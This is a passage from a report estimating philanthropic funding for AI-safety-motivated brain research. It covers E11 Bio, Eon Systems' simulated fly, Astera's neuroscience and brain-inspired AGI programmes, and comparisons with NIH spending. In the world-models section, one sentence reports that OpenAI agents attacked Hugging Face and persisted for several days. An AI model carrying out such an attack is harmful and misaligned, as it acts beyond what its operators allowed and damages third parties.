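Payne, who heads E11, presented the safety case at Foresight's 2024 workshop. According to Rao, Payne said connectomics could reveal the circuits behind social instincts, make emulation easier by reducing unknowns, and support brain-computer interfaces that keep people involved in alignment work. He thought results were possible within ten years. E11 therefore relies on both the wiring and emulation arguments, as well as on medical uses.

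The claimed hundredfold saving depends heavily on the starting point. Asimov Press compares E11's $100 million with the Wellcome estimate of around $10 billion. In their proposal to Congress, Payne and Marblestone started from $1 billion and expected a price near $30 million, about a 33-fold reduction. They described E11's current work as an attempt to cut the cost of optical connectomics tenfold. The tenfold goal is the most useful for judging E11's progress because it doesn't depend on an old estimate for a different technology.

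Focused research organizations like E11 typically have 10 to 30 staff and about five years of funding. E11's known backers include the Amaranth Foundation, which has not published the amount it gave. The $100 million is a budget for a future project, so it is not included in the strict or broad count.

### Eon Systems

Eon Systems is a company whose known funding is all investment. Untapped Ventures, one of its investors, reports a $3.5 million seed round (an early sale of shares) led by Protocol Labs. Eon says it wants humans to flourish alongside superintelligence and describes emulation as the only credible route to aligned superintelligence. Neither the strict nor the broad count includes the seed round.

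In March 2026, Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust from its antennae, and eats. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the more modest work of combining brain and body models, most of which other researchers had already published.

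The brain model has about 140,000 simple neurons and 50 million connections, which its creators took from the fly connectome. Philip Shiu, now at Eon, led the research that produced it. The body is a physics simulation with 87 joints. The two exchange information every 15 milliseconds, in a loop:

1. Something happens in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, and the software activates the matching sensory neurons.
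2. Activity spreads through the brain model.
3. The software reads a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, and turns their activity into instructions such as "turn" or "groom".
4. Separate controllers move the body, which changes what the fly senses next.

The controllers produce most of the fly's visible behavior. Engineers trained them to imitate real flies, so they can already make the simulated body walk. The brain model mainly determines when the fly goes forward, turns, grooms or eats. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn such commands into leg movements, and Eon's model includes none of them. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* points out that a short script could replace the brain model ("if dust, groom; if sugar, feed") and the video would look much the same.

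Eon acknowledges most of these limits. It chose some of the links between brain and body by hand, and used only a few of more than 1,000 descending neurons. Activity in the fly's visual system appears in the video but has little effect on its behaviour. The fly cannot learn, and it has no hunger or other internal states that change its behaviour. Escape from predators works in the brain model, but Eon has not yet connected it to the body. Another Eon page advertises the fly as having "no hand-coded behaviors" and "no machine learning", which Eon's technical account contradicts. The 91% accuracy cited on the same page comes from the earlier brain model, which had no body.

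Carboncopies, a non-profit that promotes emulation, warned against "Science by Press Release" in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. Andregg has defended his wording, saying that uploading comes in degrees. The dispute matters for safety because the emulation argument requires a copy whose behaviour people can trust in new situations over long periods. A simulated fly that cannot learn cannot show whether an emulation would keep its values, but the demonstration is useful for testing how a brain model and a body might work together.

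Eon is also scanning mouse brains using expansion microscopy. It says it has imaged 1.81 cubic millimetres at a resolution fine enough to see synapses, at one hundredth of the usual cost, and can now scan one cubic millimetre a month. A mouse brain is about 500 cubic millimetres, so scanning one at that rate would take over 41 years. Gizmodo's *Could this AI simulated brain lead to human mind uploading* reports that Eon expects to simulate an entire mouse connectome within two years. To finish the scanning alone in that time, Eon would have to work about 21 times faster, and it would still need to do the tracing and modelling. Eon says its rate is increasing. But its seed round would cover less than 2% of Schons's cost estimate for a first mouse connectome.

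### Foresight's emulation workshops

The Foresight Institute has brought many of these people together. Participants in its 2023 workshop, chaired by the emulation researcher Anders Sandberg, discussed whether emulation could arrive before AGI and which methods funders could speed up. The next workshop, in Berkeley in May 2024, drew about 60 researchers, entrepreneurs and funders, including Payne, Andregg and Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy. AE Studio and Protocol Labs, which has also invested in emulation, paid for junior researchers to attend.

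Participants at the 2024 workshop compared high-fidelity emulation with cheaper alternatives. They estimated that a lo-fi emulation would cost $20 million and take four years for a mouse, and $1 billion to $2 billion and seven years for a human. Rao warns that these figures are rough and that not everyone agreed on them. A working group at the same event allowed up to 20 years for a comprehensive human model, so the seven-year estimate deserves little weight.

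Lo-fi emulation would fit better with short AGI timelines, but it weakens the safety argument. A model trained to imitate a person could behave normally in familiar situations and unpredictably elsewhere, much like existing AI systems. The high-fidelity group considered its approach safer for this reason, although it expected human data to take 5 to 15 years.

At the 2024 workshop, Foresight also announced plans for a $1 million prize for a lo-fi mouse emulation and proposed a $20 million programme of fast grants and a grand prize. It was still looking for donors for the larger programme. Both sums are separate from Foresight's existing AI safety grants, and each counts as neuroscience funding only if Foresight awards it for brain research.

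### Connectomics without a safety reason

Public agencies and medical charities have done much more to make whole-brain maps possible. MICrONS, the project whose data the Enigma team uses, spent about $100 million to record and map one cubic millimetre of mouse brain, according to Schons. Most of that money went on the connectome. The total is nearly 30 times Eon's seed round.

In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) launched BRAIN CONNECTS, which aims to scan about one-thirtieth of a mouse brain (about 17 cubic millimetres) by 2028 and to build what researchers need for a complete mouse connectome by 2033. If Eon kept scanning at the rate it reported in March 2026, it would image that volume by the middle of 2027, though it would still have to trace and check the neurons. BRAIN CONNECTS falls outside both counts because the NIH's mission is health and its money is public. So does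 a $19 million connectomics effort under the neuroscientist Davi Bock, which other funders support for reasons other than AI safety.

The NIH may eventually help produce a mouse connectome, including the hypothalamus and brainstem, whatever AI safety donors do. A donor who pays to map another mouse brain is therefore mostly paying to have the map sooner. Mapping the brains of unusually social species, or labelling the receptors that Byrnes wants to see, would add more, since medical funders have less reason to prioritise that work.

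## The Astera Institute and brain-inspired AGI

The two largest commitments that might count as safety-motivated neuroscience come from the Astera Institute, a private foundation near San Francisco. Jed McCaleb, who founded the cryptocurrency projects Ripple and Stellar, set it up in 2020 with his spouse, the biologist Seemay Chou. In December 2025 Astera announced more than $600 million over ten years for Astera Neuro, a research programme under Doris Tsao, a neuroscientist known for her work on how the brain recognises faces. In February 2026 it announced over $1 billion over ten years for an effort to build AGI on principles taken from the brain. Dileep George, formerly of Google DeepMind, leads it.

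### One commitment or two

The February announcement leaves some doubt about whether the $600 million and the $1 billion overlap. In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, McCaleb (2026) wrote that Astera would "continue to support this effort" with the $1 billion, and described neuroscience and AGI as two closely integrated programmes, which could mean that the $1 billion covers both. However, *This Crypto Billionaire Wants To Use The Human Brain As A Blueprint* (QOSHE, 2026), a copy of a Forbes article that quotes McCaleb and George, puts the $600 million "on top of" the $1 billion. The total is therefore probably at least $1.6 billion, or about $160 million a year if Astera spreads it evenly. If Forbes misunderstood, the average would be $100 million a year.

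Astera is both donor and recipient, so it could change its plans more easily than a funder that had promised a grant to a university. It can afford the full amount, since ProPublica's *Astera Institute* lists assets of $2.62 billion at the end of 2024 and the two commitments total about 61% of that. US private foundations must generally distribute about 5% of their assets each year, and Grantable puts Astera's minimum for 2024 at $125.8 million. Astera would therefore have had to spend much of the $160 million a year on some charitable purpose anyway.

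Astera's spending on the two programmes so far is unclear, because its latest tax filing covers 2024, before it announced either one. Its expenses rose that year from $27.5 million to $106.2 million, but $81.7 million went to two donor-advised funds, which hold money until the donor recommends grants from it. Apart from grants, Astera's charitable spending was about $13 million, which would have to grow about twelvefold to reach $160 million.

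Astera Neuro is still getting started. *Chief Operations Officer (COO)*, Astera's advertisement for its first chief operating officer, described a programme costing $50 million to $100 million a year that would grow from about 20 people to more than 100. Astera had not yet built the laboratories or the facility for monkeys. By late November 2026, the programme's web page listed 13 people, including McCaleb and an intern. On 2 December, The Transmitter's *Contrary to news report, Doris Tsao ‘not moving to China’* (2026) reported that Tsao still planned to leave the University of California, Berkeley. The programme therefore probably spent well below its $60 million average in its first year, though construction and equipment may have cost far more than salaries.

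### Reading and writing the brain

Tsao's team is testing the idea that the brain builds its picture of the world by combining basic units according to rules, much as a speaker combines words by grammar. Astera (2025) describes a two-step test. The researchers will first record many neurons while animals see and do many different things, to identify the units and the rules. They will then stimulate neurons in the patterns the theory predicts and check whether this creates or alters a perception. If an animal behaved as though it saw an object that wasn't there, that would be much stronger evidence for the theory than a recording that fits it.

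In the first experiments, researchers plan to fit mice with tiny brain-computer interfaces, record their neurons as they run through mazes, and compile a library of brain states that match particular perceptions and actions. They talk of eventually giving an animal directions through a maze it has never entered. In April 2026 the programme advertised for someone to build a miniature microscope that could both image and stimulate single neurons in moving mice and rats. The microscope would rely on holographic optogenetics, in which scientists genetically modify neurons to respond to light and then shape a beam to reach only the cells they choose.

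Astera also plans work on larger brains. Wim Vanduffel, formerly of KU Leuven in Belgium, leads work on an openly accessible atlas of the macaque brain that will link what each region does to its anatomy and connections. Other projects concern how the brain tracks objects, forms abstract concepts and represents the self. Astera is recruiting a scientist to record from inside human brains.

### World models

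George's division wants AI that learns continuously, needs few examples, and plans over long periods. Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla, also from Google DeepMind, leads its research on world models, which an AI system uses to predict what will happen next and what its own actions would change.

These models will have hierarchical latent variables. A latent variable is something the system can't observe directly and has to infer. Arranging these variables in layers lets a system plan in large steps before working out the details. For a robot in a kitchen, the top layer might represent making tea, and a lower one the position of a cup. The division is also studying how a system can tell which of its many earlier actions led to a rare reward.

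The division measures its progress on tasks that people still do much better than the best AI. George hoped to have 30 researchers by the end of 2026. Tsao's findings should suggest designs for them to try, and their models should show whether her theories work outside a brain.

McCaleb's case for a new approach is partly out of date. He wrote in February that current systems cannot keep coherent goals through long sequences of actions, but the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July kept going for several days.

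### Safety among the stated aims

In December, Astera announced three aims for its neuroscience programme. The first, and the only one concerned with alignment, was AI that is far more efficient and "naturally aligned with human cognition". The second was a theory of conscious experience that could predict what someone would perceive when researchers stimulated particular neurons. The third was new medical devices, such as a visual prosthesis that would give blind people vivid sight.

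It has since become less prominent. Astera's *Understanding and engineering consciousness*, the programme's current page, describes a mission to "take consciousness from evolved to engineered" and emphasises the suffering that brain disorders cause. The page also raises the question of whether AI systems can have experiences, but this question matters mostly for the welfare of those systems and has little to do with preventing them from causing harm.

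The AGI programme has a more direct safety case. McCaleb announced it as a way to "accelerate the development of safe, efficient and aligned AGI". He said that current AI still lacks some abilities, and that it is still difficult to keep its goals aligned and explain its decisions. But the main argument on the division's own page, Astera's *Neuro-AI*, is now efficiency, while an earlier version referred to "safe and successful AGI".

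Astera treats AI safety as a third effort alongside these two. Astera's *AI Safety* names Simplex as the largest part of that effort. Adam Shai and Paul Riechers co-founded Simplex, which studies how neural networks organise information internally and is building tools to find these internal structures in leading AI models. Simplex has begun to connect its findings to neuroscience, but its main work is interpretability. Most of Astera's clearest safety spending isn't brain research, so it falls outside both counts.

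### What the counting rule gives

Neither commitment belongs in the strict count, since Astera doesn't present safety as the main reason for either. The neuroscience programme narrowly qualifies for the broad count because Astera hopes it will lead to naturally aligned AI.

The AGI programme is harder to classify because it has a clear safety rationale, but much of the money will pay engineers to build AI systems rather than fund brain research. The broad count is $60 million a year without the programme and $160 million with all of it. The higher figure is defensible as an upper estimate because Astera runs its two programmes together, with neuroscience and engineering informing each other.

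| Programme | Committed over ten years | Average per year | Strict count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astera Neuro, December 2025 | Over $600 million | $60 million | $0 | $60 million |
| Brain-inspired AGI, February 2026 | Over $1 billion | $100 million | $0 | $0 to $100 million |
| Both | Over $1.6 billion | $160 million | $0 | $60 million to $160 million |

Even the lower figure is six times the highest yearly estimate for the Amaranth Foundation, so the broad count depends mostly on how one interprets a few sentences from one donor.

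Astera may also use part of the $1.6 billion to buy shares, which the broad count would exclude. *Sharpening Astera's focus* (McCaleb and Chou, 2026) lists investments in companies among Astera's tools, along with grants, hiring, contracts and competitions.

### Steven Byrnes's fellowship

Astera also supports Steven Byrnes, who studies the innate drives behind human motives. In late November 2026, Astera still listed him as one of three current fellows, working on AGI safety "mostly via thinking about neuroscience and algorithms". Fellows usually receive support for several years and choose their own projects.

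The work's safety purpose is clear, but the share devoted to brain research has varied. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), Byrnes writes that he spent most of 2024 on neuroscience and made great progress in understanding how drives such as compassion and norm-following might work. He then sensed diminishing returns and spent 2025 trying to apply that knowledge to alignment, which he found much harder.

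A narrow reading of the strict count would include his fellowship for 2024 and little of it for 2025. Including all of it seems more sensible, because his alignment work builds directly on his neuroscience and the choice hardly affects the total. Astera doesn't publish the fellowship's cost, but it pays participants in its residency programme $125,000 to $250,000 a year, and a fellowship on similar terms would cost less than 0.2% of $160 million.

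### Would brain-like AGI be safer?

McCaleb argues that companies are investing mostly in transformers even though nobody knows how to keep such systems aligned. The brain is proof of at least one other route to general intelligence, and he expects systems built on its principles to be "more naturally aligned with how humans think and perceive". He told Forbes that if AI worked more like a brain, "there's a better chance we can understand it". George also hopes for systems that are more transparent and easier to control.

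The claim about alignment is the weaker of the two. A machine could see and reason as people do without wanting what people want. Astera's published plans are mostly about objects, concepts and planning. These belong to what Byrnes calls the learning subsystem, not to the steering circuits that supply motives. One of Astera's questions, how the self acquires motivations, relates to drives, but it is a small part of the plans.

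The claim about understanding is more plausible, because engineers might find it easier to inspect a world model with distinct layers than a transformer with billions of weights. But nobody yet understands how the brain produces intelligence, and Astera is spending $600 million to find out. Likeness to the brain therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will be easier to inspect.

Byrnes is the clearest named critic of the goal of brain-inspired AGI, even though Astera pays him. He works mainly on the danger that someone will eventually reverse-engineer or reinvent the cortex's learning algorithm, which he considers more powerful than today's language models. George's division is trying to learn algorithmic principles from the neocortex's structure and activity, so its success could bring this about.

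Byrnes and Astera both think that brains use principles missing from current AI, and that researchers can discover them. They disagree about whether discovering these principles would make the world safer if it happened before anyone knew how to give good motives to an AI built on them.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, doubts the technical premise. He told Forbes that AGI would need "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs" rather than a single sweeping one. If he is right, Astera's research is less likely either to produce a dangerous new kind of AGI or to replace transformers with something safer, because both would require brain-like methods to work very well.

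### Publishing the results

Astera intends to publish its research openly. McCaleb argues that progress on AGI will go better if many groups can contribute than if a few keep their insights to themselves. Openness would let outsiders test Astera's claims about safety and make it harder for one company to control a powerful new method. Astera also needs outside help to reach its goals. Astera's *Neuro* invites others to build on its ideas and promises to share results, data, code and methods as they appear.

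The objection to open publication is that nobody can take back a published algorithm, and those who use it could include companies with far more computing power than Astera and less interest in safety. It would also undermine the secrecy that Byrnes's hopeful scenario for emulation depends on. Open Philanthropy considered the warning about faster AI speculative in 2016, but the warning applies more directly to Astera, which is trying to build AGI as well as study brains.

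Astera says it weighs possible harms before releasing code or results, and it accepts that a particular brain-like approach might prove significantly more dangerous than others. This is hard to reconcile with its promise elsewhere that everything it funds "is released openly". Astera could answer part of the criticism by publishing a rule for when it would withhold a result. For example, it could release its work on perception, motivation and disease freely but review new learning algorithms first.

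### Flourish and the commercial case

Other organisations want to copy the brain but don't make a safety argument for it. Flourish, a company with a reported $500 million, is pursuing the brain's efficiency and makes a commercial case for it. A human brain runs on only about 20 watts. Flourish's aim overlaps with that of George's division, but its money falls outside both counts, as does Metamorphic's.

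Investors are also backing other alternatives to today's designs. AMI, the lab Yann LeCun started after leaving Meta, raised $1 billion to develop world models. This weakens McCaleb's claim that commercial investors leave such ideas largely unexplored. It also weakens the case against Astera, because if Astera stopped, others would probably continue and might publish less.

George answers that start-ups have to keep producing demonstrations to attract the next round of investment, which distracts them from basic research problems. Philanthropy removes that pressure and could give Astera time to study safety before building more capable systems. But it also removes a financial limit on how long Astera can pursue AGI.

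## The size of the pool against general neuroscience spending

Philanthropists provide between $0.4 million and $10 million a year for brain research whose main stated purpose is AI safety. Including research with several purposes raises the range to between $63 million and $175 million, and Astera accounts for almost all of the increase. The NIH in the United States spends about $10.5 billion a year on neuroscience, so even the highest estimate is less than 2% of that.

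### Adding up the funders

The table converts each funder's money into a yearly figure in millions of dollars. Most of these figures are averages or planned amounts, not actual payments.

| Funder | Strict count | Broad count | Source and status | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amaranth Foundation | 0 to 5 | 3 to 10 | The foundation's own totals since 2021, given or committed | Equal shares for its four areas |
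| Foresight Institute | 0.27 to 0.86 | 0.27 to 0.86 | Its budgets for 2026 (low) and 2025 (high), planned | Equal shares for each area, five-eighths of neurotechnology money for brain research |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, self-enhancement round | 0 to 4 | 0 to 4 | The organisers' plan for 2026 | Either none or all of it goes to brain research |
| Astera's neuroscience and AGI programmes | 0 | 60 to 160 | Astera's announcements of December 2025 and February 2026, committed over ten years | Even spending, with the AGI programme left out or included |
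| Astera's fellowship for Steven Byrnes | 0.13 to 0.25 | 0.13 to 0.25 | Pay in Astera's residency programme, estimated | Similar terms for fellows |
| **Total** | **0.4 to 10.1** | **63.4 to 175.1** | | |

In the same order, the sums are:

Strict, low: 0 + 0.27 + 0 + 0 + 0.13 = 0.40

Strict, high: 5 + 0.86 + 4 + 0 + 0.25 = 10.11

Broad, low: 3 + 0.27 + 0 + 60 + 0.13 = 63.40

Broad, high: 10 + 0.86 + 4 + 160 + 0.25 = 175.11

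In the strict count, Amaranth's low figure is zero and its high figure is $25 million over about five years. Zero is probably slightly too low, since Granted AI lists "AI safety through neuroscience" among the causes the foundation has supported, separately from connectomics and neurotechnology companies.

Foresight's figures depend on how much of its neurotechnology money goes to brain research. A Foresight Institute list of five past projects gives a rough check on the five-eighths share. Two projects, a simulation of brain development and a protocol for mapping whole brains with light microscopes, are clearly brain research. Two others build AI models that borrow the repeating small circuits of the cortex, and the last adapts debate-mapping software to chart the neurotechnology field. The share is therefore two-fifths if only the first two projects count and four-fifths if the AI models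 count too, which would put Foresight's high figure between $0.55 million and $1.1 million. Either value would barely change the totals.

The table leaves out several sums to avoid double counting. Foresight's row already includes any of its 2026 money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund that goes to brain research, which would be about $99,000 on the table's assumptions. Amaranth's row includes its gifts to E11 Bio and any share of the $18 million for Forest Neurotech that came from James Fickel.

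### What moves the total most

The assumption about how to count Astera's AGI programme accounts for $100 million of the $112 million difference between the low and high broad estimates. If Forbes was wrong and Astera's $1 billion already includes the $600 million for neuroscience, the high estimate falls to $115 million.

Even the low estimate depends on one phrase about alignment among Astera's several aims, and a stricter reader might not count Astera's funding on that basis. Without Astera's two programmes, the broad count falls to $3.4–15.1 million a year.

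Amaranth is the largest uncertainty in the strict count and accounts for about half the range. Most of the rest comes from the self-enhancement round. Amaranth's true figure is probably near zero, so the strict total is more likely to be below $5 million than near $10 million.

Coefficient Giving, Manifund and the former Long-Term Future Fund are missing from the table because nobody has sorted their grants by this rule. A single overlooked grant of $1.8 million, the average for Coefficient Giving's AI and catastrophic-risk funds in 2025, would raise the low strict estimate more than fivefold but the low broad estimate by less than 3%. The broad estimate would change much only if the table had missed another donor on Astera's scale.

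The broad count also probably runs ahead of actual spending, because it uses Astera's ten-year averages while the programmes are still growing.

Nobody appears to have published a total for this pool, but the number of recipients provides a partial check on these estimates. Foresight names five neurotechnology grantees. Together they would have received $220,000 at $44,000 each, the average of Foresight's first ten grants, or $1.5 million at $300,000 each. The equal split implies $1.8 million to $2.3 million for neurotechnology from the first three budgets in Foresight's series. Foresight has described more projects than it has named recipients, so its list is probably incomplete, but the comparison suggests that the equal split is more likely to overstate neurotechnology funding than to understate it.

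### The NIH and the BRAIN Initiative

The NIH is the largest public funder in this comparison. For the 2026 fiscal year, which ended in September, Congress gave it a base budget of $47.2 billion, according to the Society for Neuroscience's *February 2026* update. That included $429 million for the BRAIN Initiative, a programme that has developed tools for studying the brain since 2013.

The initiative has two sources of money. Ten NIH institutes contribute a base amount from their own budgets. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 added a sum Congress fixed in advance for each year up to 2026. The figures for 2022 to 2025 come from NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget*, and those for 2026 from The Transmitter's *Neuroscience, BRAIN Initiative gain budget in bad NIH funding bill*.

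| Fiscal year | Base | Cures Act | Total budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $234 million | $195 million | $429 million |
| 2025 | $230 million | $91 million | $321 million |
| 2024 | $230 million | $172 million | $402 million |
| 2023 | $230 million | $450 million | $680 million |
| 2022 | $468 million | $152 million | $620 million |

The initiative lost more than half its budget between 2023 and 2025. Its Cures Act money nearly tripled in 2023, but Congress cut its base funding by $238 million at the same time. When the Cures Act money shrank in 2024, Congress kept the base at that lower level. By contrast, the Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that Congress mostly maintained the NIH's overall funding in 2025, at $47.035 billion, and that the main exception was a $280 million cut to precision medicine and brain research.

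The recovery in 2026 came almost entirely from a scheduled rise in the Cures Act money, which has now ended. The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* reports that 150 organisations asked for $468 million before the 2027 fiscal year began, exactly twice the 2026 base. If Congress only repeated the base, the BRAIN Initiative would have $234 million, and Astera's average commitment to neuroscience alone would equal about a quarter of that.

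The BRAIN Initiative is a small part of the NIH's neuroscience spending. Mesa (2025), in *Establishing a baseline*, added up every grant the agency classed as neuroscience. The total rose from $4.2 billion in 2008 to $10.5 billion in 2024, or from 17.3% to 28.4% of NIH funding for outside researchers. Mesa's sources attribute the growth to large research programmes and the rising burden of brain disease in an ageing population.

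The NIH defines neuroscience broadly. Software searches the text of each project for terms chosen by experts, and one project can fall into several categories, according to NIH's *Funding for Various Research, Condition, and Disease Categories (RCDC)* (2026). The definitions cover clinical trials and health services research as well as laboratory work. A trial of a dementia drug and a study of how mice recognise shapes can therefore both count towards the $10.5 billion.

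The 2024 figure is a better basis for comparison than a newer one because NIH changed its method for the 2025 data, published in June 2026, to reduce double counting. NIH (2026) warns that some apparent falls since 2024 reflect this change rather than actual cuts. It has not published estimates by category for 2026 or 2027.

The number of new projects can also fall sharply while budgets stay stable. In *NIH awarded 37 percent fewer neuroscience-related grants in 2025*, Mesa compared that year with the average of the previous nine. The agency had spent nearly all its money, but a new policy required it to pay for many multiyear grants in full at the start. The two institutes that specialise in neurological disorders and mental health together made 1,243 new grants, down from 1,833 in 2024, although their budgets hardly changed.

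The European Human Brain Project's budget averaged about €100 million a year, based on Mineault's total. That is in the same broad range as the safety-motivated pool if Astera's money is counted, and about ten times the highest strict estimate.

### Private donors with other reasons

Philanthropists also give large sums for brain research without mentioning AI safety. The latest example is the Stanford Digital Brain Project, which Stanford's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute announced on 2 November 2026. The venture capitalist Mark Stevens and his wife, Mary, are paying for it with help from the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Stanford declined to disclose the amount.

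Its researchers plan to record about 14,000 hours of brain activity from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours each. They will use magnetic resonance scanners to locate activity to within millimetres, and wearable magnetic sensors to time it to within milliseconds. They will train a single model on both kinds of data. They hope it will show finer detail than either instrument can measure, and even rival recordings from inside the skull, but they have not yet tested this.

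The project closely resembles research that the Amaranth roadmap recommends. It would produce a digital twin of the human brain, and AI developers could use its open data to train models on human brain activity. But the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) gives the project's goals as faster neuroscience and better care for people with brain disorders, so neither count includes the gifts, whatever their size.

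In June 2026 the Allen Institute, a research non-profit in Seattle, launched a Brain Health accelerator with $400 million in commitments over 14 years. The programme targets Alzheimer's, Parkinson's and three other degenerative diseases (Rice, 2026, *Allen Institute Launches $400M Brain Health Accelerator*). Its scientists want to find out which cells fail first in each disease and to develop genetic treatments. The institute contributed $200 million through the Fund for Science and Technology, and the Bezos family committed $100 million. The remaining $100 million comes from Amazon's cloud computing business, the NIH and EverythingALS, so not all of the money is philanthropic.

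The full $400 million averages about $29 million a year, nearly three times the high strict estimate. The two philanthropic contributions average $21 million.

Penny and Phil Knight gave Stanford $75 million in 2022 and another $90 million in 2026 for research on why some people's brains stay healthy in old age. According to Stanford University's *Gift advances research into brain resilience and aging*, the initiative funded 69 projects in its first four years. The 2022 gift averages about $19 million a year over those years, so the Knights' support for this programme was probably larger than all the philanthropy in the strict count.

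### Dollars per $10,000

To compare the pool with public spending, divide its yearly total by the agency's budget and multiply by 10,000. For the low broad estimate and all NIH neuroscience, this gives:

$63.4 million ÷ $10,500 million × $10,000 ≈ $60

For every $10,000 that the NIH spends on neuroscience, philanthropists commit about $60 to brain research partly for AI safety reasons. The table gives this ratio for the other estimates.

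| Safety-motivated money per $10,000 of | Strict count | Broad count | Broad count without Astera's programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All NIH neuroscience, 2024 ($10.5 billion) | $0.38 to $9.63 | $60 to $167 | $3.24 to $14.39 |
| BRAIN Initiative, 2026 ($429 million) | $9 to $236 | $1,478 to $4,082 | $79 to $352 |

Every ratio changes by a factor of about 24 depending on which spending total is used as the denominator. The pool looks negligible next to all neuroscience spending, but much of that spending goes to dementia, addiction and other illnesses that have little to do with how a brain forms goals or recognises objects. The comparison is accurate about money but is little evidence of whether anyone else is doing similar research.

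Basic neuroscience is the fairest comparison, because the safety-motivated projects mostly record, map and model healthy brains. The BRAIN Initiative is an imperfect stand-in. Like the safety funders, it pays for cell atlases, wiring maps and recording tools, but other parts of the NIH, other public agencies and private institutes also fund basic research. The true ratio for basic neuroscience therefore lies between the figures in the table's two rows, probably well below the one in the bottom row.

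The high broad estimate doesn't compare well with either row because it includes money that Astera will spend on engineers building AI. The low broad estimate is more suitable, but changes in public funding can alter the result even if philanthropy stays the same. If the BRAIN Initiative's budget fell to $234 million, the $1,478 in the table would rise to about $2,700.

### What public NeuroAI is for

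Public spending on NeuroAI alone would be the closest comparison in subject, but it is hard to total. NeuroAI is still a new official priority at the NIH. *The role of neuromorphic principles in the future of biomedicine and healthcare* (Hwang, Falcone and colleagues, 2026) reports that the director of the BRAIN Initiative publicly introduced it as part of the programme's expected research plans only in August 2025. The aims of publicly funded NeuroAI are much clearer than its budget, and safety is a minor aim.

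The best evidence is the National Science Foundation's workshop that same month, which brought together about 70 researchers and programme managers. The organisers published a report in January 2026. In October, Anthony Zador and many other participants drafted a shorter paper from it, also called *NeuroAI and Beyond*. The paper argues that AI has three gaps that larger models alone are unlikely to close.

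One gap is physical interaction. Zador and colleagues point out that AI can pass professional examinations while household robots struggle with chores. A human fingertip has about 240 touch sensors per square centimetre, and springy muscles and tendons help control movement. Animals' brains and bodies evolved together, whereas engineers usually design a robot's body and its controls separately. The participants want engineers to copy animals by designing the two as one system.

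Zador and colleagues also consider AI's learning brittle. Most models stop learning when training ends, and can fail without warning when conditions change. The brain learns at several speeds. The hippocampus stores single events quickly, while the cortex absorbs general patterns slowly, partly during sleep. Zador and colleagues propose AI systems with several such memories and signals that control when and how much to learn.

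The last gap is energy efficiency. They estimate that training a leading language model takes about 50 gigawatt-hours of electricity, enough to run a human brain for about 285,000 years. They recommend chips that store and process information in the same place and use power only when a signal arrives. Their long-term target is a machine that matches today's large computing clusters while using less than one kilowatt.

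This work discusses safety mostly in connection with machines that share space with people. The January version of *NeuroAI and Beyond* asks how to design robots with guaranteed safety, meaning that they make correct decisions and do not cause physical damage. It also asks about using the psychology of bias to develop better alignment strategies. Its short answer to that question concerns well-meant actions that do harm, such as content moderation that overcorrects and produces absurd results.

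The October paper has a paragraph on ethics and safety covering robotic assistants, prosthetics and brain-computer interfaces. In it, Zador and colleagues worry about who is liable for accidents, whether machines that model emotions could manipulate people, and how regulators could certify a system that keeps learning. They do not discuss AI systems that escape human control, the danger that most concerns the funders in the strict count.

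Some of the technical proposals could still help with that danger. The participants recommend a layered design for robots, in which simple lower levels have formal safety guarantees and flexible upper levels learn. They also hope that future robots will learn to recognise the ethical side of their actions from internal goals, much as toddlers learn that hurting others has consequences. This hope is close to Byrnes's interest in social drives, but it is one long-term aim in a plan mainly about capability.

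The NIH's aims are further from AI safety. The agency held its own NeuroAI workshop in November 2024, with nearly 2,000 attendees. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Bridging Brains and AI* emphasises understanding the brain as a biological computer, building energy-efficient machines and improving health, but does not mention AI safety.

The same scientific idea can therefore have different justifications depending on who might pay for it. In the Amaranth roadmap, Zador argued that retracing evolution could produce AI that is easier to align. In the October paper, he and his colleagues recommended starting AI networks from compact, genome-like rules because the networks could then need less data and training.

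## Comparison with spending on interpretability

A donor worried about AI is more likely to weigh brain research against interpretability than against a dementia trial. Researchers in both fields try to explain a network by studying its internal workings, and they seek money from the same AI safety funders. They also share ideas. For example, Anthropic's interpretability team borrowed the term "global workspace" from a theory of human consciousness to describe where its model Claude holds thoughts that don't appear in its output.

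In practice, interpretability researchers have more access to what they study than neuroscientists do. They can read every weight in an AI model and every activation (the number each artificial neuron produces as the model runs). They can also change any of these numbers and run the same input again. Neuroscientists record a small, noisy sample of an animal's neurons and can never return the animal to exactly the same state.

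### Neuroscientists who study AI models

Some neuroscientists now work on AI models, so the comparison depends on whether their funding counts as neuroscience or interpretability. The simplest rule is to classify each grant by whether it funds research on brains or on AI models, regardless of the researchers' training. Simplex, which Astera funds, therefore counts as interpretability. The study by Lad and colleagues counts as neuroscience because it analyzed data from macaques, even though it used an interpretability method.

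Funding for a project that studies both brains and artificial neural networks should be split according to the project's budget, or equally if the budget is unknown. Classifying grants by the researcher's profession would raise the neuroscience total whenever a neuroscientist moved into interpretability, even if brain research did not increase.

### Philanthropic and public grants

The funders listed in *AI safety funder bulletin* gave about $550 million to AI safety in 2025. Many of the underlying figures are best guesses, and some money appears twice because one funder passes it to another. The bulletin does not break down the total by research topic, so the share for interpretability has to be worked out from individual grant lists.

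Those lists suggest that interpretability receives a small share of the money. In its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $276,000, or 0.8% of the round, for Timaeus, a non-profit that studies how structure develops inside AI models during training. Of that $276,000, $206,000 was a matching pledge. The AI Safety Fund's second group of 11 grants, worth more than $5 million, included no project with interpretability in its title, according to the Frontier Model Forum. One grant went to Apollo Research for "black box" monitors, which do not use information from inside the model.

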